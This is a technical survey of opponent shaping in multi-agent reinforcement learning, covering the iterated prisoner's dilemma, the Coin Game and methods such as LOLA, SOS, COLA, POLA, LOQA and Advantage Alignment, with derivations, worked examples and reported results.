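# Cooperation among learning agents without knowledge of how the others learn: access requirements and sample costs

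## Why independent learners fail to cooperate, and what it takes to change that

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward later. An agent learning alone faces an environment with fixed rules, but when several learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so what counts as good behaviour for one shifts as the others learn.

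The problem is worst in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Self-interested agents that learn such a game at the same time tend to settle on the outcome that is bad for all of them. In opponent shaping, an agent tries to prevent this by choosing its behaviour, or its learning updates, to steer what the other agent learns. In this field, "opponent" means any other learning agent in the game, even one whose interests largely match the agent's own.

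### Games, policies and learning steps

The usual formal setting is a stochastic game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the players' actions, and a reward for each player at every step. A player's policy assigns a probability to each action, given what the player has observed. A player's return is the sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.96, a common choice, a reward 17 steps away counts about half as much as one now.

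The value of a state is the return a player can expect from it. A Q-value is the expected return after taking a particular action in that state. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value, and it measures how much better that action is than the player's average behaviour. All three depend on the other players' policies as well as the player's own.

Policy gradient methods directly adjust a policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The learner estimates which direction of change would raise its expected return fastest, moves the parameters a small step in that direction, then plays again and repeats. In practice, this makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

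### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, played over and over by the same two players. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. If the game is played once, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If the game is repeated forever, players can respond to each other's past moves, which adds infinitely many equilibria, some of them cooperative. Equilibrium theory does not determine which equilibrium two learners will reach.

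Most work on the game uses memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a player with a fixed memory-one policy. Their proof does not extend to an opponent that learns, because that opponent's current policy depends on all the earlier rounds.

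Tit-for-tat, the best-known memory-one policy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each earn −1 per round, while two constant defectors each earn −2. A defector can exploit a tit-for-tat player only once before the retaliation begins. Tit-for-tat became famous through Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every type of tournament.

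Tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, but a policy can also do so only some of the time. Press and Dyson showed that some memory-one policies fix the ratio between the two players' gains over the mutual-defection payoff, whatever the other player does. With the payoffs in the table, one policy that keeps its player's gain at three times the other's cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player has cooperated and never after it has defected. The other player's best reply is to always cooperate, which earns it about −1.57 per round instead of the −2 from mutual defection, while the first player gets about −0.71. This is extortion, meaning play that makes cooperation the opponent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. With a ratio of 1, the same formula gives tit-for-tat. In Press and Dyson's simulations, a player that improved its own score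 in small steps against a fixed extortionate policy ended every run conceding the maximum.

Some papers score the game differently. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. The sign of a nonzero average identifies its scale, because the first scale has no positive scores and the second has no negative ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. No conversion turns one game into the other, because on the second scale defection gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

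### The Coin Game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing a single action. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced the Coin Game, in which a player has to work out a whole sequence of moves. Two players, red and blue, move around a 5×5 board on which red and blue coins appear. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

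The players' combined score is highest when each takes only coins of its own colour. But a player gains 1 point from any coin it takes, so each has an incentive to take every coin in reach. When a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. If both take every coin they can, this happens half of the time, and their expected score is zero. A formula gives the value of a pair of memory-one policies in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this game the agents must estimate the value of a pair of policies from play, usually with neural networks that carry a memory from step to step.

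### Why naive learners drift to defection

A naive learner improves its own return while treating the others as a fixed part of the environment. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' policy parameters and V₁ for the first player's expected return. The first player's update is then

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁,

where δ is the size of the step. The second player does the same with its own return at the same moment. Foerster and colleagues ran 50 such pairs on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The average reward was −1.98 per round, almost exactly that of constant mutual defection.

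*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows why independent learners fail to cooperate when their policies respond only to the other player's last move. It defines a player's reciprocity as its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the other player defects. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b. If the first player cooperates a little more often, the second player's rate of cooperation rises by that amount times its reciprocity, r₂. For each unit of extra cooperation, the first player loses c and gains b·r₂, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if r₂ exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 for the payoffs in the table.

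Few untrained opponents meet that standard. If both probabilities are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, reciprocity exceeds 1/2 in one case out of eight. Take an opponent that cooperates 60% of the time after a cooperation and 40% after a defection. Its reciprocity is 0.2, so each unit of extra cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by 1 directly and raises it by 0.4 through the opponent's response. The naive learner therefore cooperates less, its opponent does the same for the same reason, and both move towards constant defection.

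The first player could escape this outcome by raising its own reciprocity above 1/2. The opponent's next learning step would then move towards cooperation, and each unit of that cooperation would add 2 to the first player's payoff. The naive update misses this gain because the gain comes entirely through a change in θ₂, which the derivative holds fixed. Each player's step therefore ignores its effect on the other's next step. Extortion relies on the same threshold. The policy described above has a reciprocity of 5/7, which is high enough that cooperating raises the opponent's payoff, but no higher than needed for the ratio it enforces.

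Independent learners also fail to cooperate in richer settings. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of selfish agents on the Coin Game, and the agents converged to grabbing coins of every colour. In test games, selfish agents paired with each other scored about 2 points each, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards scored about 68 each. However, a selfish partner can easily exploit agents trained this way, so training for the common good does not solve the problem when the partner may not share that aim. Memory is necessary for reciprocity, but it does not remove the equilibrium in which both sides always defect. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two language models that learned naively also ended in mutual defection.

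Independent learners do sometimes cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 naive learners who all played one another. When every learner had the same step size, the population ended in constant defection. When step sizes varied widely, it reached generous tit-for-tat, which repays cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. The slow learners kept their initial reciprocity long enough that the others did better by cooperating. Populations of ten gave mixed results, though. Adding noise to the learners' updates led large populations to cooperate, but an isolated pair defected with or without it.

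*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each Q-value and usually takes the action with the highest one. It proves that if the estimates start high enough, two copies of a learner can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy, win-stay, lose-shift. Mutual defection yields less than estimated, so its estimate falls until the untried alternative has a higher one. The proof assumes that both players share a single table of estimates, so they do not learn independently. It also requires a discount factor larger than the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. That ratio is exactly 1 on both of the payoff scales above, and the discount factor is below 1, so the guarantee covers only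 dilemmas with a weaker temptation to defect.

So selfish learning does not always end in defection, but neither exception helps much when an agent meets a single unfamiliar learner and controls only its own behavior.

### What an agent must know about the other

An agent needs some information about another agent's learning to take account of it. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) argue in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that existing methods are impractical because they require either direct access to the opponent's learning rule and gradients or an exponential number of samples. "Access" can mean several things, and methods that lack one kind often rely on another.

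| Kind of access | What the agent has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The numbers inside the opponent's policy, such as network weights | Working out exactly how a learning step would alter the policy |
| Policy | The opponent's probability of each action in each situation | Computing values without having to sample them |
| Actions | A record of the opponent's moves | Fitting an approximate model of the policy |
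| Payoffs | The opponent's payoff table, or the rewards it receives during play | Estimating which outcomes the opponent will learn to seek |
| Learning rule | The procedure by which the opponent changes its policy, including its step size | Predicting the next update |
| Reset | The power to return the opponent to its untrained state | Rehearsing against the same learning process many times |

An agent can usually see its opponent's actions. Any other access to the opponent is normally privileged, meaning that it provides information or control the agent could not get from its own observations, actions and rewards. Even perfect observation of an opponent's policy would not reveal its exact parameters because, as Foerster and colleagues point out, shuffling the units of a neural network changes its weights but not its behaviour.

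Learning rules are also hard to guess. Zhou and colleagues list features of modern training that a simple model of the opponent would miss, such as per-weight step sizes, experience replay and exploration bonuses. They also consider resets unrealistic when interests partly conflict, and it is hard to see why a rival would agree to start over for someone else's benefit.

A learning-rule-agnostic method makes no assumption about how the opponent learns, but it may still use the opponent's rewards or policy, so the label covers only one row of the table. Even a naive learner can have access to this information. In the matrix games of Lee and colleagues, the naive baseline receives the opponent's full policy after every match because it computes its gradient exactly, but it doesn't account for future changes in that policy.

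### How to count samples

Learning also requires interaction, and sample complexity is the amount an algorithm needs to reach a given quality of policy. Papers measure it in units of very different sizes. A round is one simultaneous choice by the players, or one step in a grid game. A match is one play of the repeated game, usually followed by a policy update; grid-game papers call it an episode. A lifetime is a sequence of matches over which the agents keep learning without a reset, and some papers call it a meta-episode or a trial.

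In the prisoner's dilemma tournament of Lee and colleagues, a lifetime has 50 matches of 20 rounds each, or 1,000 rounds. Their Coin Game lifetime has only 16 episodes of 16 steps, but each agent plays 512 copies of the game in parallel, or 131,072 steps in total. Foerster and colleagues likewise used batches of 4,000 episodes for their sampled updates. Agents that learn to cooperate "within a few updates" may therefore have played the game many times.

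It also matters when an agent uses its samples. With some methods, the agent trains in advance against simulated opponents and starts the real game with a finished policy or a finished way of learning. This training can be very long without lowering the agent's payoff in the real game, but it requires simulated opponents that resemble the later real ones, and often the ability to reset them. With other methods, the agent needs no simulated opponents and learns from scratch when it meets the real one. Its early mistakes then lower its payoff, and the opponent is changing while it learns.

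### The main approaches

Existing methods differ in how much access to the opponent and how many samples they need. LOLA, introduced by Foerster and colleagues, predicts the opponent's next learning step and differentiates through it, which requires extensive access to the opponent. A related group of methods doesn't explicitly predict that step. These methods use estimates of the opponent's Q-values or advantages instead, so they need to know the opponent's rewards. Meta-game methods treat a whole match as a single move and the opponent's entire course of learning as the game. They don't need to know the learning rule because they replay that course many times, so their main requirement is a large number of samples.

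The Reciprocator agent of Zhou and colleagues receives an extra reward for returning good and harm, and otherwise learns by ordinary policy gradients. Another approach trains an agent against many different partners, so that it learns to recognise how a new partner behaves and adapt during play. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) does this with sequence models, networks that read the history of play as a series. These agents adapt within a single episode without built-in assumptions about the co-player's learning rule, but they need a sufficiently diverse set of training partners.

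## Predicting the other agent's learning step and differentiating through it

If the opponent's next update depends on the agent's policy, the agent can choose a policy that makes that update more favorable to itself. Foerster and colleagues based a learning rule on this idea, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

The case for LOLA rests only on self-interest. An agent that treats a learning opponent as fixed misjudges its own environment, and a LOLA agent misjudges it less. A LOLA agent maximises its own return, with no added reward for helping the opponent, and the opponent need not agree to anything. The designer doesn't write tit-for-tat into the policy either, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a cooperative and a selfish policy for the Coin Game and then wrote a rule for switching between them.

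### Deriving the update

Write V₂ for the second player's expected return, and keep θ₁, θ₂ and V₁ from the naive update. Where a naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), a LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the opponent has taken one more learning step. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner with step size η, so that

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

If this step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which uses only the value and slope at the current point, gives

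V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The agent then differentiates the right-hand side with respect to θ₁. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) yields the ordinary naive gradient. The product yields two terms, because both Δθ₂ and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ depend on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues kept only the term in which Δθ₂ changes, since that one captures the agent's influence on the opponent's learning. With δ as the agent's own step size, the update is

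θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The last part is the second-order term, also called the shaping term. Apart from δ, it has three factors.

| Factor | What it measures | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ∂V₁/∂θ₂ | How the agent's return changes when the opponent's policy changes | The opponent's parameters |
| ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ | How the opponent's gradient changes when the agent's policy changes | The opponent's parameters and payoffs |
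| η | How far the opponent moves along its gradient | The opponent's step size |

The whole product is also correct only if the opponent learns by following the plain gradient of its own return.

### A worked example

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, player 1's value is −2 − x + 2y and player 2's value is −2 + 2x − y. Each player's gradient with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −1 whatever the other does, so neither can influence the other's learning step. The cross-derivatives are zero, the shaping term vanishes, and LOLA reduces to naive learning, which moves both players towards defection.

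Repetition changes this. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p after player 2 cooperates and q after player 2 defects, while player 2 cooperates with a constant probability y. In the long run, player 1 cooperates in a fraction py + q(1 − y) of rounds. Substituting this for x makes player 2's gradient 2(p − q) − 1, which is positive when player 1's reciprocity, p − q, exceeds 1/2. The cross-derivative is now 2 for p and −2 for q.

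Start from p = q = y = 0.5. Each of the two probabilities applies in half of the rounds, and cooperating costs player 1 one point, so the naive gradient is −0.5 for both. Player 1 gains 2 for each unit of extra cooperation from player 2. The shaping term is therefore 2 × 2 × η = 4η for p and −4η for q, and the full update is proportional to

- −0.5 + 4η on p,
- −0.5 − 4η on q.

With η = 0 both probabilities fall. Once η exceeds 0.125, p rises while q falls, and player 1 moves towards tit-for-tat.

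Staying at tit-for-tat requires a larger η. When p and y are close to 1 and q is close to 0, p applies in nearly every round, so the naive gradient on it is about −1. Player 1 gains only about 1 from each unit of extra cooperation by its opponent, because it repays that cooperation. The update on p is then about −1 + 2η, which is positive only if η exceeds 0.5. A LOLA agent that assumes its opponent learns slowly may therefore start moving towards tit-for-tat but never settle on it.

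### The original experiments

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA with exact gradients in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents ended with an average reward of −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for pairs of naive learners. By the paper's measure, the LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time and the naive learners 20.8%. Lee and colleagues repeated the exact-gradient version in 2026 and obtained −1.04.

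When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, who earned −1.99 each in that experiment, but the LOLA agent gained more. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each, so a player does better with LOLA than with naive learning against either type of opponent. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order agent, which expects its opponent to take a LOLA step. Against an ordinary LOLA agent it earned −1.17 and its opponent −1.14, so both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents. They left open whether an adversary that searches globally, instead of following gradients, could exploit LOLA.

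Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which the agents still had each other's exact parameters but estimated the gradients from play, as most games require. An ordinary policy gradient weights each reward by a sum that measures how the player's parameters affected the probabilities of its past actions. To estimate the cross-derivative, a LOLA agent multiplies each of the opponent's rewards by two such sums, one for each player. The estimate is correct on average, but multiplying two noisy sums makes it noisier. LOLA pairs earned −1.17 per round, and the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.19 to 0.34.

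LOLA-OM (LOLA with opponent modelling) does not need access to the opponent's parameters. The agent watches the opponent's actions, finds the parameters that make those actions most probable, and uses them in place of θ₂. It refits the model to recent play as the opponent changes. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. LOLA-OM agents did so about 60% of the time, and naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA-OM still needs the opponent's rewards to estimate V₂, and it still assumes that the opponent takes a naive learning step.

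The Coin Game figures are now mainly of historical interest because Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report, in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, that bugs in the original program make them irreproducible. One bug always settled ties in favour of the red player. The exact results on the prisoner's dilemma do not depend on that program and have held up.

### SOS: stability

LOLA can leave both players worse off than naive learning would. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a small game that shows how. Two riders sit on a tandem, facing opposite ways, and apply forces x and y to the pedals. The first tries to minimize the loss (x + y)² − 2x, and the second (x + y)² − 2y. Each rider wants to pedal forwards, but the tandem moves coherently only if the two forces nearly cancel.

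Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their losses then sum to zero. With a step size of 0.1, two LOLA agents settle where x + y = 4/3, at an average loss of 4/9 each. At x + y = 1, each agent's own gradient is zero, but the shaping term is not. Each LOLA agent pushes harder, expecting the other to ease off, and both end up worse off because both do this. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

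Removing the shaping term fixes the problem. The agent still predicts the opponent's step, but treats the prediction as something its own policy cannot affect. This is an older algorithm by Zhang and Lesser, which Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead. They prove that LookAhead converges to stable fixed points if it starts nearby and takes small enough steps. At a fixed point, every player's own gradient is zero, and a stable fixed point is roughly the multi-player counterpart of a minimum. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma because they lack the shaping term, which favours reciprocity.

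Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) multiplies the shaping term by a weight between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. If shaping opposes the LookAhead step, SOS lowers the weight enough that the combined step still points broadly the same way as LookAhead's. If the players' gradients are close to zero, which suggests a fixed point nearby, the weight falls with the square of their length. Otherwise the weight is 1.

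SOS also restores the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped in their derivation, because LookAhead's stability comes from it. In the worked example, restoring the term changes the updates to −0.5 + 5η and −0.5 − 5η, so the move towards tit-for-tat begins at η = 0.1.

SOS has the same local convergence guarantee as LookAhead. In 300 runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, its losses were almost identical to LOLA's, and in the tandem game they averaged zero. The guarantee covers only convergence, however, and agents can converge to a poor outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues let shaping fade only very close to a fixed point, to keep the agents from settling on a bad one. SOS keeps all of LOLA's access requirements, and an agent needs both players' gradients even to calculate the weight on shaping.

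### COLA: inconsistent assumptions

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly predicts that the other will take a naive learning step, when in fact both take LOLA steps. Researchers had suspected that this mistake causes the arrogance in the tandem game, and Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested this in *COLA*.

One way to correct the mistake is to have each agent anticipate more levels of the other's reasoning. A second-order agent expects a LOLA opponent, a third-order agent expects a second-order opponent, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, then in the limit each agent predicts the other's update exactly. Willi and colleagues call such a pair of updates consistent. But the updates converge only if η, which they call the look-ahead rate, is low enough for the game. In the tandem game with a rate of 1, their measure of inconsistency was 128 for LOLA and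 131,072 for the sixth-order version. Each further order also requires a higher derivative.

Consistent LOLA (COLA) solves for consistency directly. Two neural networks, f₁ and f₂, take both players' parameters as input, and each outputs an update for one player. Training brings them as close as possible to satisfying

f₁ = η · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁,

f₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

for parameters drawn at random from a chosen region. Each player's update is then the right gradient step given the other's update. This takes no derivatives beyond the second, and in the tandem game it cut the inconsistency to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

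In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA with a high look-ahead rate found a noisy version of tit-for-tat with a nearly optimal total payoff. Its updates were only roughly consistent, with a score of 1.06, but those of fourth-order LOLA were far less consistent, with a score of 381. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, every method that Willi and colleagues tried ended in mutual defection, as the worked example would suggest for a small η. They also tested an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. COLA was the only method that reliably found the fair split, and it did so only at a high look-ahead rate.

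Consistency did not eliminate the arrogance. Willi and colleagues prove that a consistent pair of updates can fail to preserve any stable fixed point of the tandem game, and in their experiments COLA did not settle on those points either. The problem therefore comes from mutual shaping itself, because two agents that predict each other correctly can still push each other away from a good outcome.

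COLA needs the opponent's payoffs, parameters and gradients. It also replaces one assumption about the opponent's learning rule with another. Its equations hold only if the opponent applies the matching COLA update at the same rate, so its prediction is wrong against a naive learner.

### POLA: dependence on parameterisation

LOLA measures learning steps by the change in parameters, but payoffs depend only on behaviour. Suppose that both players in the worked example store the log-odds of cooperating, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p. At p = q = y = 0.5 they behave as before, but p now rises only if η exceeds 2, rather than 0.125. With η = 1, LOLA therefore raises p if the players store probabilities and lowers it if they store log-odds.

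A researcher could choose a new η here, but Zhao and colleagues show that tuning is not always enough. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma equivalent to the original, tuned each method's settings, and averaged the final policies over 20 runs. The table gives the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Method and form of policy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the other cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
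|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, one parameter per situation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

With one parameter for each of the five situations, LOLA learns tit-for-tat exactly, but with a neural network it often learns to defect, even though the network can represent the same policies. When Zhao and colleagues kept the five parameters but mixed them through an invertible matrix, LOLA never found tit-for-tat. This dependence on parameterisation is particularly awkward for LOLA-OM, because an agent that fits a model to observed behaviour has to choose a parameterisation for the model, and that arbitrary choice affects its own update.

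Proximal LOLA (POLA) replaces the gradient step with a search for a better policy that stays close to the old one in behaviour. The agent chooses new parameters θ₁′ to maximise

V₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β · D(old policy, new policy),

where D measures how far the action probabilities have moved and β sets the penalty for moving them. The opponent's predicted parameters θ₂′ solve the same kind of problem for V₂, given θ₁′. Since the formula refers only to policies, Zhao and colleagues could prove that, if each problem has a single best solution, players who behave identically receive updates that leave them behaving identically.

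Agents can rarely solve these problems exactly, so they approximate the solution with many small gradient steps. Zhao and colleagues tested this approximation on the prisoner's dilemma, with policies that take the whole history of play as input, and on a corrected 3×3 Coin Game. POLA pairs nearly always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and came close to the highest cooperative score in the Coin Game. They also defected against an opponent that always defects. LOLA pairs cooperated much less reliably in both games.

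To produce these results, each POLA update used 200 outer steps, each requiring three batches of 2,000 simulated games. That is 1.2 million games per update, each 50 steps long.

POLA did almost as well with a fitted model of the opponent as with direct access to the opponent's parameters. To fit the model, the agents played 400,000 real games between updates, in 200 batches of 2,000. An agent using a fitted model still needs a simulator with the correct rules of the game, an assumption about how the opponent learns, and the opponent's rewards to train the model's value estimates.

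### When the opponent learns in another way

All of these methods assume a formula for the opponent's next step. Zhou and colleagues object that such a formula leaves out much of modern training, but some of these omissions matter more than others, because the shaping term depends only on how the opponent's step responds to the agent's policy.

An auxiliary loss, an objective added to the return, moves the opponent's parameters in ways that a LOLA agent does not predict. If that objective doesn't depend on the agent's policy, it adds nothing to the derivative, and the shaping term is still correct. A replay buffer, a store of past games from which the opponent keeps learning, does more harm. The agent's latest behaviour is only part of the opponent's training data, so it has a weaker effect on the next update but keeps affecting many later ones, which LOLA ignores. *Scaling Opponent Shaping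 to High Dimensional Games* (2023) attributes this short horizon to the difficulty of estimating the higher-order gradients that a longer forecast would need. The meta-game method of *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) avoids such gradients.

Optimisers such as Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, cause a different error. The opponent in the worked example has a single parameter, so rescaling its step is equivalent to changing η. With many parameters, the shaping term sums the effects through all of them, some positive and some negative. Rescaling each parameter's step separately can change the sign of the sum, and the agent would then push the opponent the wrong way.

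Shapers have succeeded even when their assumptions about the opponent's learning were badly wrong. In the full-history prisoner's dilemma of Zhao and colleagues, every agent modeled its opponent as taking plain gradient steps, although all of them learned with Adam. POLA pairs cooperated anyway. Researchers also tune η to get good results instead of measuring it from the opponent, so it is not an estimate of how fast the opponent learns. Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA in a tournament against Q-learners and other algorithms that do not follow the naive gradient, including one that changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. LOLA had the highest average return on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA-OM came second of nine in the prisoner's dilemma tournament of Lee and colleagues, although only one of its eight opponents was a naive learner.

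This evidence suggests that a rough prediction of which behavior the opponent's learning will favor is often enough in small games. It doesn't settle the objection, because none of these experiments included an opponent with a replay buffer or an auxiliary loss. Two POLA agents also make the same wrong assumption, which is an easier case than facing an unfamiliar learner.

The usual reply is that an agent can model what it doesn't know. LOLA-OM and POLA with fitted models estimate the opponent's current policy, but they still rely on an assumed rule for how that policy will change. To answer the objection fully, an agent would have to infer the learning rule from play. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies this problem for an opponent whose rule is one of F known candidates. All the candidates are count-based rules, which use tallies of past play, and have a memory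 of m rounds. An agent can identify the true rule in a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to mF, and then calculate the best sequence of moves against it.

An agent can also earn payoffs while it learns, by treating the F candidate rules like slot machines with unknown payouts. Over T rounds, this method guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff against the actual opponent, minus a shortfall that grows in proportion to √(FmT) + m, where m is the memory length in rounds. With 100 candidate rules, a memory of 10 rounds and payoffs of at most 1 per round, the shortfall over 100,000 rounds is about 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Over 1,000 rounds it is about 1,000, which is more than half of the best possible payoff, so the method guarantees nothing.

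Both methods depend on a short list of candidates and an opponent whose behaviour is affected only by the last m rounds. The agent can therefore try one approach, wait for its effects to disappear, and then try another. If the opponent is a neural network trained from a replay buffer, the effects can persist, because each attempt to find out how it learns also changes its weights.

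## Steering the other agent through estimates of what it values

LOLA and its successors calculate the opponent's next learning step, which requires knowing the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. A weaker assumption may be enough, namely that an opponent that learns well becomes more likely to take the actions that are worth more to it, whatever its learning rule. An agent that changes the value of the opponent's actions therefore changes what the opponent learns, without needing a formula for the learning step.

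In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the opponent ignores the past and the agent's reciprocity is r. Cooperating lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises it by 2r in the next, so its Q-value for cooperating exceeds its Q-value for defecting by 2γr − 1. The agent chooses r, so it controls which action is worth more to the opponent.

### LOQA: a model of the opponent built from Q-values

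Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, turned this idea into an algorithm, Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness. Write Q₂(s, b) for the opponent's Q-value for action b in state s. A LOQA agent assumes that the opponent chooses b with probability

π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where the sum runs over all the opponent's actions b′. An action worth 1 more is then about 2.7 times as likely. In the example above, with γ = 0.96, the modelled opponent cooperates 27% of the time if the agent ignores its moves (r = 0) and about 72% if the agent copies them (r = 1).

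The opponent's Q-values include rewards from later in the game, which depend on how the agent responds. The modelled policy π̂₂ is therefore a function of the agent's own parameters θ₁, and the agent can differentiate it. An ordinary policy gradient learner moves θ₁ along A₁ · ∇log π₁(a | s), averaged over the steps it has played, where π₁ is its policy, a its action and A₁ its advantage. LOQA adds the modelled opponent to the same expression:

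A₁ · [∇log π₁(a | s) + ∇log π̂₂(b | s)].

Both gradients are with respect to θ₁. The added part changes the agent's policy so that the opponent gets more value from moves that turned out well for the agent and less from moves that turned out badly for the agent.

To calculate the added part, the agent needs an estimate of Q₂. For the action that the opponent actually took, the agent adds up the opponent's discounted rewards over the rest of the game. For the other actions it uses a critic, a network trained to estimate values. Only the sum of actual rewards contributes to the gradient, which works out as

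∇log π̂₂(b | s) = (1 − π̂₂(b | s)) · ∇Q₂(s, b).

The agent estimates ∇Q₂ as in an ordinary policy gradient, using the opponent's rewards in place of its own. The estimate requires no second derivatives or simulated learning steps, and the agent can compute it from the games it has just played.

LOQA uses the opponent's rewards but not its parameters or step size. Aghajohari and colleagues also gave their agents the opponent's critic, although they note that an agent could train a substitute. Zhou and colleagues point out that LOQA still differentiates through a model of the opponent's policy.

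### Advantage Alignment: removing the policy model

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) carried out that differentiation analytically, and the resulting update contains no policy model. The derivation starts from the term LOQA adds, A₁ · ∇log π̂₂.

1. Assume that the opponent's probability of taking an action is proportional to exp(βQ₂), where β measures how strongly it favours better actions. (This β is unrelated to POLA's.) Ignoring the sum in the denominator, log π̂₂ is βQ₂ and its gradient is β∇Q₂.
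2. Count only the part of Q₂ that comes from later steps, since the agent cannot respond to a move before then. This part is γ times the opponent's value in the next state.
3. Apply the policy gradient theorem to that value. Its gradient is a discounted sum, over later steps, of the opponent's advantage A₂ times ∇log π₁ for the agent's action at that step.
4. Every earlier step k now forms a product A₁(k) · A₂(t) with every later step t. Collect all the products that affect the agent's action at step t.

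The result is an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where the sum runs over all steps k before t. The bracket is a running tally of how much better or worse than expected the game has gone for the agent. The sign of the extra term depends on this tally and on whether the present step is good for the opponent.

| Agent's past advantages | Opponent's present advantage | Effect of the extra term on the agent's present action |
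|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Encourages it, which returns a benefit |
| Positive | Negative | Discourages it, which spares the opponent a loss |
| Negative | Positive | Discourages it, which withholds a benefit |
| Negative | Negative | Encourages it, which returns a harm |

When the tally is negative, the extra term points away from the update that would raise the opponent's return (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025).

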